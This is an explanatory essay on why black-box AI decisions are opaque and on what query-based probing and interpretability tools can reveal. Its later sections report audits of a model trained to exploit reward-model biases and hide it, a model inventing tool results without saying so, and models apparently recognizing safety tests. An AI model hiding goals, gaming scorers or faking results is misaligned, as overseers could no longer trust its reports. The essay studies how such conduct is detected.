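# Why black-box decisions cannot be read directly, and what coarse explanations can tell an operator

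## Black boxes, transparent models and the operator's question

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but not why one leads to the other. Engineers took up the phrase during the radar research of the Second World War, and today it mostly describes artificial intelligence. Banks, hospitals and courts use AI systems whose individual decisions nobody there can explain, but an operator still has to act on them. The operator is whoever runs or supervises the system and must accept, override, correct or stop it. Researchers have built many tools that offer the operator a partial explanation, usually a statement of which inputs mattered to a decision and how much. What an operator can soundly conclude from such a statement depends on why the system is opaque and on what the operator needs to know.

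A model here is a procedure that turns inputs into an output. A lender's model might take an applicant's income and debts and return a probability of default or a plain yes or no. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine how the inputs combine. People can choose them by hand, but in machine learning a training algorithm chooses them by working through many examples with known answers and adjusting the numbers until the outputs fit. A simple credit score may have a dozen parameters, while a large language model may have many billions.

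A local explanation of a model accounts for one decision, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour across all inputs. The global explanation can be far longer. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from lending. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a short credit history and a bad past trade, or at least four bad past trades, or a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent trades. The full rule could have hundreds of such clauses. An applicant who meets one clause needs to hear only that clause, because it is enough to refuse her whatever else is in her file. She then has a complete explanation of her own refusal but knows almost nothing about how the lender treats anyone else.

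### Two meanings of "black box"

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale popularized the term "black box" for algorithms in 2015. In his definition, quoted in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), we can observe inputs and outputs but "cannot tell how one becomes the other". The definition doesn't specify why we cannot tell. The owner may keep the internals secret, or the internals may be open to inspection but nobody can understand them. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper on simulations and machine learning, makes the same distinction between restricted access and complexity beyond human comprehension.

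COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because its maker treats the formula as a trade secret. It takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin argues from its documentation that people could understand the model if the company published it. A neural network with published parameters is a black box because people cannot tell from those numbers why it made a decision. A court order or a better contract can open a secret model, whereas making an incomprehensible one understandable takes research, possibly a lot of it. With an open but complicated model, an analyst at least knows which variables go in and what form the model has. With a secret one, outsiders may not even be able to submit test cases.

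Both problems can arise in one dispute. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the Society for Computers and Law reported in *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). When the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the judges had to deal with trade secrets, which is the access problem. They also dealt with the other problem, that a person can have the formula and still not understand the decision, and held that sending the customer a complex mathematical formula would not satisfy the duty to explain.

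Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and states may hide how a system works. Most people cannot read code, so a system that is plain to a specialist can be opaque to them. Machine learning at scale can also produce procedures that do not match the way people reason, so specialists struggle to understand them too. Burrell's division usefully separates two kinds of "access without understanding", because hiring an expert helps people who cannot read code but does much less about the mismatch with human reasoning.

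*Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) offers a newer scheme, which classifies opacity by who knows, or could know, the reasons for a decision. Opacity is shallow when a bank tells a customer that "the system has decided" but could find out the reasons if it wished. Standard opacity, the usual "black box", is when the bank's own analysts do not know the reasons either. Opacity is deep when the analysts could not know them, whatever effort they made. Müller builds on a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a process is opaque relative to a particular person at a particular time, so the same system can be transparent to the engineer who wrote it and a black box to the clerk who runs it.

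The clerk's position can be worse than any of these lists suggests. *Update Opacity* (2026), which concerns what users can know about changes to an AI system, describes a clinician who has the documentation of an update but no realistic chance of reading it during acute care. The system is opaque to the clinician when making a decision at the bedside, even though nobody is hiding anything and the clinician might understand the document given a free hour.

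*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) counts everything that runs on neural networks, including language models and image generators, as a black box in the harder sense, opaque both in practice and in principle. The claim about practice is the one that affects an operator now. The claim about principle, like Müller's deep opacity, is a prediction about what future research cannot achieve, and an operator does not have to accept it. Someone who must decide this afternoon whether a refusal stands can see the decision but not the reasons for it, whether legal restrictions or the system's mathematics hide them. It makes sense to use one term for both situations, as long as nobody assumes that a remedy for one will work for the other.

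### What a transparent model looks like

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Zachary Lipton divided the field's many uses of "interpretable" into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc (after-the-fact) explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from the model. Post hoc explanations often don't show how the model works.

Lipton describes three standards of transparency. Under the strictest, a person can take the model's inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Under a weaker standard, each part of the model need only have an intuitive meaning. The third standard applies to the training algorithm, for instance whether one can prove that it will converge to a single solution.

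A model that passes the strictest test can be very short. Rudin reproduces one that a learning algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
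4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

For a woman of 22 with two prior offences, the first rule does not apply but the second does, so the model predicts arrest. An operator can see from the rules that her sex made no difference, because the model uses it only for people aged 18 to 20, and that with one prior offence the prediction would have been no arrest. If a clerk typed 22 instead of 32, reapplying the rules with the correct age shows that the prediction was wrong. None of this requires a special method of explanation, because the rules themselves explain the prediction. Rudin reports that these few rules predict about as accurately as COMPAS does with its 130 factors.

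A points score works in the same way, with a little arithmetic. Another model in Rudin's paper estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. Its parameters are the points for five items, which all fit on an index card. For example, a person gets one point for at least two prior arrests and loses one for being 40 or older at release. A man released at 45 with two prior arrests and nothing else on the list scores 1 − 1 = 0, which the accompanying table converts to a risk of 26.9%.

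Following a model's working in this way is called whitebox transparency. A model can lose it by being too large. Lipton objects to calling linear models and decision trees interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable, since a rule list with thousands of entries may be harder to follow than a compact network. Even a readable parameter can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who sees only a positive weight could conclude that vaccines cause flu.

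When nobody can follow how a model reaches a decision, the decision can still be explained post hoc. Lipton observes that people explain themselves this way, and that how someone decides may be quite separate from how they account for the decision afterwards. Some post hoc methods need access to the model's internals. Others need only the ability to feed in cases and observe the answers, and the partial understanding they give is called blackbox interpretability.

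### The 2017 claim

The Future of Life Institute's survey *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* puts "transparency of whiteboxes" and "interpretability of blackboxes" under separate headings. Richard Mallah, who wrote it as input for the institute's 2017 Beneficial AI conference, called the two qualitatively different because individual black-box decisions are inscrutable "by definition". He added that a report can still show an operator how the decision would have differed under different inputs, or which features of the input mattered most, and that this gives some understanding of models "in a coarse-grain manner".

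If a black box is a system whose reasons nobody can read, then the claim that black-box decisions cannot be read directly is true by definition. The claim is informative only once somebody specifies which real systems fit that definition and for how long. COMPAS, for example, would stop fitting it on the day its owner published the formula. Mallah's categories suggest that the type of system does not determine whether it is a black box. He listed rule lists under whiteboxes, along with the visualization of what neural networks have learned, but he also listed neural networks under black boxes. The two categories seem to differ mostly in whether researchers look inside the system or vary its inputs and watch what it does.

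The second half of the claim is about understanding *models*, but a few lines later Mallah suggested that measures of input influence might be the simplest way to report why a black-box algorithm reached a *particular decision*. The two statements are hard to reconcile. If a single decision is inscrutable, an influence measure cannot give the reason for it as the second rule did for the prediction about the 22-year-old woman, only something weaker. Both halves of the claim therefore need testing, the first by asking whether the decisions of real systems are as unreadable as the definition implies, and the second by asking whether the remaining coarse understanding is good enough for operators' work.

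### What the operator needs to find out

Oversight includes several kinds of work, the most basic of which is catching wrong input data. According to Rudin, typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS questionnaires and sometimes determine who gets bail. If each of 130 entries independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of questionnaires contain at least one error (1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>). The operator would like to know which errors changed the decision.

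An operator may also need to find out whether a forbidden factor influenced a decision. For example, a hiring decision may be illegal if it depends on race, directly or indirectly, and Lipton notes that the usual measures of accuracy give little assurance that race played no part.

Judges often know things about a case that the database does not contain, and may override a score because of them. To decide how far to adjust the score, they need to know what it already includes. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

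The operator has two further needs that concern the system as a whole. The first is to predict how it will handle the next case, so as to plan for its behaviour. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition* points out that using an unpredictable system may be legally negligent if the user can foresee that the unpredictability will lead to danger. The second is to know when to withdraw the system. Lipton describes a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma, presumably because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer had died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have taken away the care that had kept these patients alive. A coarse report that asthma lowers the predicted risk would have been enough to alarm any doctor, without an account of how the model arrived at a single score.

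The asthma case should not raise expectations too far, because it concerns a pattern across many patients, while checking an input or overriding a decision depends on one person's file. A forbidden factor can matter at either level. Müller adds that people who ask "why?" about a rejected credit card application want a justification as well as a cause. The person who acted on the system's output owes them that justification.

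### A loan decision small enough to calculate

An invented lender brings these demands down to a size where one can check every answer by hand. Its system takes three yes/no inputs: whether the applicant has a high income, whether the applicant has a long credit record, and whether the applicant owns a home. The hidden rule approves a loan when income is high and at least one of the other two inputs is "yes":

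approve = high income AND (long credit record OR homeowner)

Each input is "yes" for half the applicants, and the inputs are independent, so each of the eight possible combinations describes one eighth of the applicants.

| High income | Long credit record | Homeowner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
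| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |

The lender approves three of the eight combinations, or 37.5% of applicants. The system refuses the applicant in the bottom row, who has none of the three advantages. Anyone who knows the rule can see that she fails both parts, the income requirement and the requirement of a record or a home. The operator, who does not know the rule, sees three noes and a refusal, and would see the same if the lender considered only home ownership.

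## Why one decision does not show its reasons from outside

An operator who sees three "no" answers and a refusal knows one row of the lender's table. The table has eight rows, and each can hold either of two decisions, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules for three yes/no inputs. The refusal eliminates the half that would have approved this applicant, leaving 128 that fit what the operator saw. One of these approves all homeowners and nobody else, and another approves everyone except applicants with these three answers.

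### Counting the rules that are left

If the operator can send the system invented applications, an obvious test is to change the applicant's answers one at a time. The operator tries one applicant with only a high income, one with only a long credit record and one with only a home. The lender refuses all three, because the first has neither a record nor a home and the other two have low incomes. The operator now knows four of the eight rows, and 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 rules still fit them.

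So no single change would have got this applicant her loan. That is worth knowing, but it is tempting to go further and conclude that none of the three inputs matters to the lender. A lender who refuses everybody would indeed have given these four answers. So would a lender who approves anyone with at least two of the three advantages. These rules and the real one differ only in rows that the operator has not tried:

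| High income | Long credit record | Homeowner | Real rule | Any two of the three | Refuse everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | approve | approve | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | approve | approve | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse | approve | refuse |

What the applicant can do to get a loan depends on which rule the lender uses. Under the two-of-three rule, she could get one by building up a credit record and acquiring a home. Under the real rule, those changes wouldn't be enough without a higher income, and under the last rule nothing would help. Only two of the 16 remaining rules ignore home ownership completely, but the odds that it matters aren't necessarily 14 to 2, because lenders don't choose their rules at random.

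Each further answer halves the number of remaining rules, and after all eight only the real one is left. Without any assumptions about the rule, an operator needs all eight answers to identify it. After trying seven rows, the operator still has two candidates, because the seven answers carry no information about the eighth.

Eight queries are easy to run, but each additional yes/no input doubles the number needed. With 30 inputs, a complete check takes 2<sup>30</sup> queries, or about 1.07 billion. That would take 34 years at one query per second, or 12 days at a thousand per second. The owner of a fast model could do this, but an outsider who has to file applications could not. With 130 yes/no inputs, as many as COMPAS has factors, a complete check would take more than 10<sup>39</sup> queries, which no computer could run.

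Changing one answer at a time is still practical, at 31 queries for 30 inputs, but it leaves more than a billion combinations of answers untested. Testing every pair of changes takes another 435 queries. In the loan example, this would have revealed the effect of income, which is why some measures of influence change several inputs together. The operator would still miss a rule that responds only to three simultaneous changes.

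### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even an operator who has years of past cases, or knows that the model predicts well, does not have enough to identify the model's reasons. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this difficulty the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories. In his example, a statistician has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman writes out three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them.

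Breiman was writing about data from nature, which he also drew as a black box. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains that this implies statisticians could not determine which model had generated their data. An operator with a file of past decisions is in much the same position, except that the unknown process is the lender's model and the operator may be able to query it.

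In the loan example, suppose one analyst guesses that the lender requires a high income and a long record, and another guesses a high income and a home. Each guess is wrong about one row in eight, so each predicts 87.5% of decisions correctly. But they are wrong about different rows, so they contradict each other on a quarter of all applicants. Now suppose that in the lender's files everybody with a long record also owned a home, and nobody else did. Both guesses then match every past decision, and nobody could tell from the files which of the three is the real rule, however many thousands of cases they contain. Ruling out both guesses would take two new applicants with high incomes. If the lender approved one with a home but no long record, the first guess would be wrong, and if it approved one with a long record but no home, the second would be wrong.

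*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* describes a real counterpart.

This 2025 paper cites a credit-scoring study in which two models made identical predictions for every data point, although gender influenced one of them and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. Comparing those predictions would not help an operator find a forbidden factor. Resubmitting the same applications with the gender changed would be a much better test.

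Models can also be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) distinguishes these conflicting predictions from cases where the predictions match and only the importance of the inputs differs. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, explain that as long as a model makes any errors, another model can make the same number of errors about different people. Developers choose among such models, often without knowing it, whenever they select data or an objective.

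*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines how often this happens to real people. Singh and Castillo studied the task performed by RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. They used records of past releases to build 78 scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups, then applied them to 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, but all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people.

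That is more agreement than the models' error rates guarantee. Singh and Castillo derive a formula for the lowest agreement a set of models can have, given their error rates. For 78 models that are each wrong about a third of the time, roughly the error rate of their scoring models on this group, the minimum is only 55%. The models disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off. But the weights they gave to the inputs varied widely, so even when the models all agreed, they may have reached their prediction by different scoring rules.

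Other tasks give very different figures. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained sets of 50 medical-imaging networks that differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. The share of images on which the networks were not unanimous ranged from 1.2% for a set that classified blood cells to 50% for a set that read breast ultrasounds. These shares correspond to the 30% of Catalan inmates on whom the models were not unanimous, not to the 9% disagreement between random pairs of models.

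In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, changing only random elements of the training, and compared pairs that gave the same answer to the same input. Standard explanation methods often picked out different parts of the input as most relevant for the two networks, especially when the starting weights differed. This suggests that the networks may work differently inside, but Apicella and colleagues caution that it is not proof.

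A deployed model still has definite reasons for its decisions. The lender's model refused the applicant because of particular inputs. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. It can tell the applicant why this model refused her without showing whether an equally accurate model would have approved her. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that if one would have, she might have grounds to question whether the decision was fair. Frohnapfel and colleagues want organizations that use high-risk systems to receive information about such disagreements between models, which would at least show an operator which decisions deserve review.

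### When questions from outside are enough

The Future of Life Institute's survey claimed that individual black-box decisions are inscrutable by definition. This holds for a single observation with no assumptions, which leaves 128 possible rules. But an operator who has tried all eight combinations can explain the refusal as well as someone who has read the rule.

The operator still would not know which procedure the lender uses. A lender could give two points for a high income and one each for a long record and a home, approve anyone with at least three points, and make the same eight decisions. The operator does not need to know the procedure to find out whether a typing error changed the outcome.

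Knowing something about the rule in advance can save a lot of queries. Suppose the operator knows that an advantage never counts against an applicant. Only 20 of the 256 rules satisfy this condition, and four answers can be enough to single out the real one:

- The lender approves an applicant with a high income and a long record, so it must also approve one who has a home as well.
- It approves an applicant with a high income and a home.
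- It refuses an applicant with only a high income.
- It refuses an applicant with a record and a home but a low income, so it must refuse everyone with a low income.

The four applications from the one-at-a-time test would have left nine possible rules under the same assumption. The choice of queries therefore matters a lot, though an operator who didn't know the rule would need some luck to pick the better four on the first try. Singh and Castillo similarly required that rehabilitation never raise a risk score in their models, and they suspect this helps explain why the models agreed so often.

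A limit on the number of inputs that matter helps even more. Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, studied rules that depend on at most *d* of *n* yes/no inputs when nobody knows which ones. Their proof shows that a fixed list of about 2*d* · 2<sup>*d*+1</sup> · ln(2*n*) queries can distinguish every such rule from every other. For 30 inputs of which at most three matter, this comes to 2 · 3 · 16 · ln 60, or 394 queries after rounding up, instead of 1.07 billion. So few can be enough because each application shows the lender's response to one combination of answers for every one of the 4,060 possible sets of three inputs.

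However, the list has to cover every combination for every trio. If it misses one and the lender refuses every application on the list, the operator cannot tell whether the lender refuses everybody or approves only the missing combination. The assumption also has to be true. If a fourth input matters, or the lender updates the model partway through, the operator may settle on a wrong rule without noticing.

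An operator who can tolerate some mistakes may not need to choose the queries. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that identifying a rule exactly may require seeing every possible case, to exclude rare exceptions. Probably approximately correct learning therefore requires only a rule that, with high probability, errs on a small share of future cases. It also assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class of fairly simple rules.

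Suppose, for instance, that a lender approves everyone who gives the required answers to some of 30 yes/no questions and ignores the rest. There are 3<sup>30</sup> such rules, since each question can require a yes, require a no or not count. A standard calculation gives the number of randomly drawn past decisions that the operator needs:

(ln 3<sup>30</sup> + ln 100) / 0.05 ≈ 752

With that many, the operator can be 99% confident that any rule of this kind that fits them all will be wrong about at most 5% of future applicants.

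A rule that correctly predicts 95% of the lender's decisions would be good enough for planning next month's lending, but it is much weaker as an explanation of one refusal, which takes more evidence than prediction. The applicant may be among the 5% the rule gets wrong. Even if the rule predicts her refusal correctly, it may do so from the wrong input. For example, if records and homes always went together in the lender's files, the rule may use one when the model used the other.

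How much an operator can learn about the reasons for a single decision depends on the number of possible inputs, how freely the operator can submit queries, and what the operator already knows about the rule. With enough queries, an operator may be able to work out why a small lending model made a decision. This is far harder for a language model, because even ten-word messages from a vocabulary of 10,000 words have 10<sup>40</sup> possible versions, and the operator cannot assume that only three of the words matter.

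## Why access to the weights does not make a decision readable

An operator who has a model's weights (its parameters) has the complete rule the model follows and does not need to infer it from the model's answers. The operator can run any input through the model and record every activation, the intermediate numbers computed between input and output. Software can also calculate gradients, the rates at which the output would change if any of these numbers changed slightly, which some researchers use as explanations. But a large language model's rule consists of billions of numbers, unlike the rule list for predicting arrests, which fit in one sentence.

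### Exact numbers without names

A typical language model with eight billion parameters uses nearly all of them to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A person doing one multiplication per second would need about 250 years to compute a single token. Such a model fails Lipton's strictest standard of transparency.

A computer can do the same arithmetic in a fraction of a second, but this only reproduces the answer. It is harder to work out what the numbers mean. Unlike the three inputs that someone at the lender labelled, a language model's activations have no labels, because the training algorithm only has to make the outputs fit. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a blog post by Anthropic about its Claude models, describes the strategies models learn in training as inscrutable even to their developers.

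Labels would be easier to add if each unit of a network stood for one concept. Suppose that the lender runs its rule on a tiny network with two internal units. Unit 1 adds one point for a high income and one for a long credit record. Unit 2 adds one point for a high income and one for a home. The network approves anyone whose two units total at least 3, so it makes the same eight decisions as before. Four of them are enough to show the difficulty:

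| Applicant | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high income, long record, home | 2 | 2 | 4 | approve |
| high income only | 1 | 1 | 2 | refuse |
| long record and home, low income | 1 | 1 | 2 | refuse |
| none of the three | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |

The two applicants in the middle rows produce identical activations, although one lacks a record and a home while the other lacks income. Both units respond to income, but each also responds to something else, so neither represents income alone. An analyst could still work out what the units do, because the network has only a handful of weights.

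Large networks seem to do this on a huge scale. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has units, so the concepts have to overlap. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) names superposition as one suspected reason why a single unit in a language model typically does several unrelated jobs. Overlap does less harm in a real network than in the toy lender, because most concepts are absent from most texts and so rarely interfere with each other.

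Researchers try to undo the overlap with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each activation as a sum of a few items, called features, from a very long list. A person or another model names each feature after looking at the texts that activate it. The naming is a weak point. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training rewards only accurate reconstruction of the activations, so nothing forces the features to be readable. A name can also fit something that only tends to occur along with what the feature tracks.

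### One answer traced from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used features of this kind to follow individual answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model would give the same output whether it had memorized the answer from a similar sentence or had first identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital.

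The researchers first built a more readable substitute for part of the model. Language models of this type alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and layers that process the information at each token. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes how to train a substitute for the processing layers. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, few of them active at a time. The researchers kept the original attention layers, but copied the attention pattern from the original model's run on the prompt being studied and held it fixed. Wherever the substitute's numbers differed from the original's, they added a correction, called an error node, which nobody can interpret.

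They then calculated how strongly each active feature promoted or suppressed other features and the final answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram whose points are features and whose arrows show these effects. They deleted the weak connections, labelled the remaining features and grouped related ones by hand. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features promoted "Texas" features, the word "capital" promoted features for naming a capital, and together these promoted "Austin". A direct connection also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used both the two-step route and a shortcut at once.

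So far this was a hypothesis about the stand-in. The researchers tested it by changing the corresponding activations in the original model:

| Change inside the model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | Features for naming a capital weakened, while "Texas" barely changed |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model gave an answer that was not a capital |
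| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The California test is the most convincing because the graph predicted a specific new answer and the original model gave it. Agreement among the features is weaker evidence, because the editing technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the answer. Šekrst and Geld accept the test as the best standard available, but note that the "Texas" being manipulated is still part of the substitute model.

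The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. A graph cannot show why the model moved information from one word to another, because they held the attention pattern fixed. A trained person needs an hour or two to get the overall picture for one prompt, and checking it can take longer.

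An operator reading the rule list for arrests knows that the second rule determined the prediction for the 22-year-old and that nothing else affected it. The Dallas graph shows only that one route through "Texas" contributed to the answer, though that is still more than the output alone could show. If an operator wanted to know whether a model had used an applicant's nationality, a confirmed route of this kind would be strong evidence that it had, but finding no such route would prove little. Lindsey and colleagues similarly see a significant chance that a safety audit would miss the computation that matters.

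### Turning activations into sentences

Tracing takes too much labour for everyday use, so researchers have tried to get written descriptions straight from the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation where a word would normally go and writes a short text about it. The second receives only that text and produces a reconstruction of the activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. The pairs for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

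Text descriptions of a model's activations can provide good leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and sometimes before anything in the message suggested it. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

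Individual statements in these texts are much less reliable. The easiest to check are those about the passage the model was reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a replication study, reports that the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 were right about themes 64% of the time, named people and things 28%, and details 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to a claim that recurs over several tokens.

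The replication used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and somewhat dated model, with a fifth of the original training documents, and did far worse. Only 7.6% of the statements were true by the end, down from 21% before the reconstruction training began. In another experiment, the researchers started the training from deliberately false descriptions. The resulting pair scored 0.68 for reconstruction, almost as good as the normal pair's 0.70, but 99.3% of its statements were untrue.

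A good reconstruction score does not show that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld explain that a text can carry enough information to identify an activation without describing what the activation does, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without summarizing it.

None of these percentages measures whether the descriptions are right about *why* a model did something, because there is usually no known answer to check them against. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) created cases with a known answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each correct option, then a final question with the mark beside a wrong one. When the model got the final question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again. If the model then answered correctly, the mark had caused the error. Another AI system then tried to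 tell, from a description of the model's activations, which errors the mark had caused.

Bazzani and Mossing also improved the method by feeding it activations from more layers and earlier tokens and by briefly rewarding true statements. Most test scores rose, but the score for detecting the influence of the mark did not, and training beyond the first 100 of 500 rounds didn't help either. One explanation they offer is that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, better descriptions of the activations will not show an operator which input changed the decision.

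The method was better at detecting invented results. When a broken tool made a task impossible, Qwen3-8B sometimes invented a result without saying so, and descriptions of its activations could contain phrases such as "mock license records". False alarms occurred in about 1% of readings of transcripts without inventions. An operator could use the alarms to choose which cases to review.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related tool, the activation oracle, as a version of the model that engineers train to answer questions about activations, using questions with known answers. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tested oracles on passages of at most 64 tokens. Given the activation at the last token, the oracles answered one question about the gist and one about a detail. They scored 0.42 out of 1 for one model and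 0.50 for another. The researchers' own method, which first reconstructs the passage from the activation and then has a separate model answer from the reconstruction, scored 0.62 and 0.64. Even this method missed more than a third of the available credit on questions about a short passage's content, and the test did not cover what the model did with that content.

An operator also can't tell from an oracle's answer whether it is a guess, because, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes, the answer is plain text with no sign of certainty. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, just rewording a question shifted the scores by as much as 10%. An operator who asks "Did the applicant's nationality matter?" suggests an answer that an oracle can elaborate on without having found anything.

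### Auditors with and without internal access

A tool that produces many false statements may still help an investigator who checks its leads. Researchers can test this by giving some investigators the tool and others only the model's ordinary inputs and outputs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a comparison on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately corrupted. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, the automated scorers that guide a language model's training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the documents described a preference for chocolate. AI agents investigated the model, and an agent succeeded if it found that the model's odd habits exploited known scoring errors.

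Agents that could only talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations found this root cause. The researchers had not reliably seen agents do this with earlier tools unless the agents could also search the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of exploiting a scorer.

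The written descriptions were not always useful either. When agents could search the training text that contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the descriptions added nothing. The descriptions also didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd habits. Success also depended on which layer the researchers read. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models. The researchers knew where to look because of earlier work, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have.

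*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviour that nobody had planted, which is closer to an operator's work. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B got the range of a function wrong in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a piece of code. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min" but did not act as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts.

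The researchers collected many such experiments and asked an AI agent to predict their results. The agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools led to better predictions than the conversation alone. This result held for different target models and predicting agents, and after an overnight attempt to optimize how the agents used the tools.

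The tools usually detected both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but rarely the connection between them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with several exercises from 2025 and 2026 in which such tools clearly helped investigators. Those exercises used models with planted secrets. A planted secret stands out inside a model because it is unrelated to the conversation, whereas an ordinary cause, such as a misleading parameter name, is already visible in the prompt.

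The agents in the comparison could read activations but not change them, which put the internal tools at a disadvantage by ruling out tests like the California swap. But the experiments that established the right answers only involved changing the prompt and rerunning the model, which requires no internal access. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at one or two dollars. They also reviewed four published cases, including the Russian replies, in which natural language autoencoders had supplied the explanation. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

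The case for internal readings is stronger when rerunning the model cannot settle the question. For instance, developers want to know whether a model behaves well in a safety test because it has recognized the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such recognition in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in writing. They found the same signs in 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both about designing evaluations. Rewriting the evaluation prompts to look more realistic did not make the signs more common, and often made them less common. Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way. The readings seem to track some difference between tests and real use, but the evidence does not show that the model recognizes the tests.

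### Designing models that people can read

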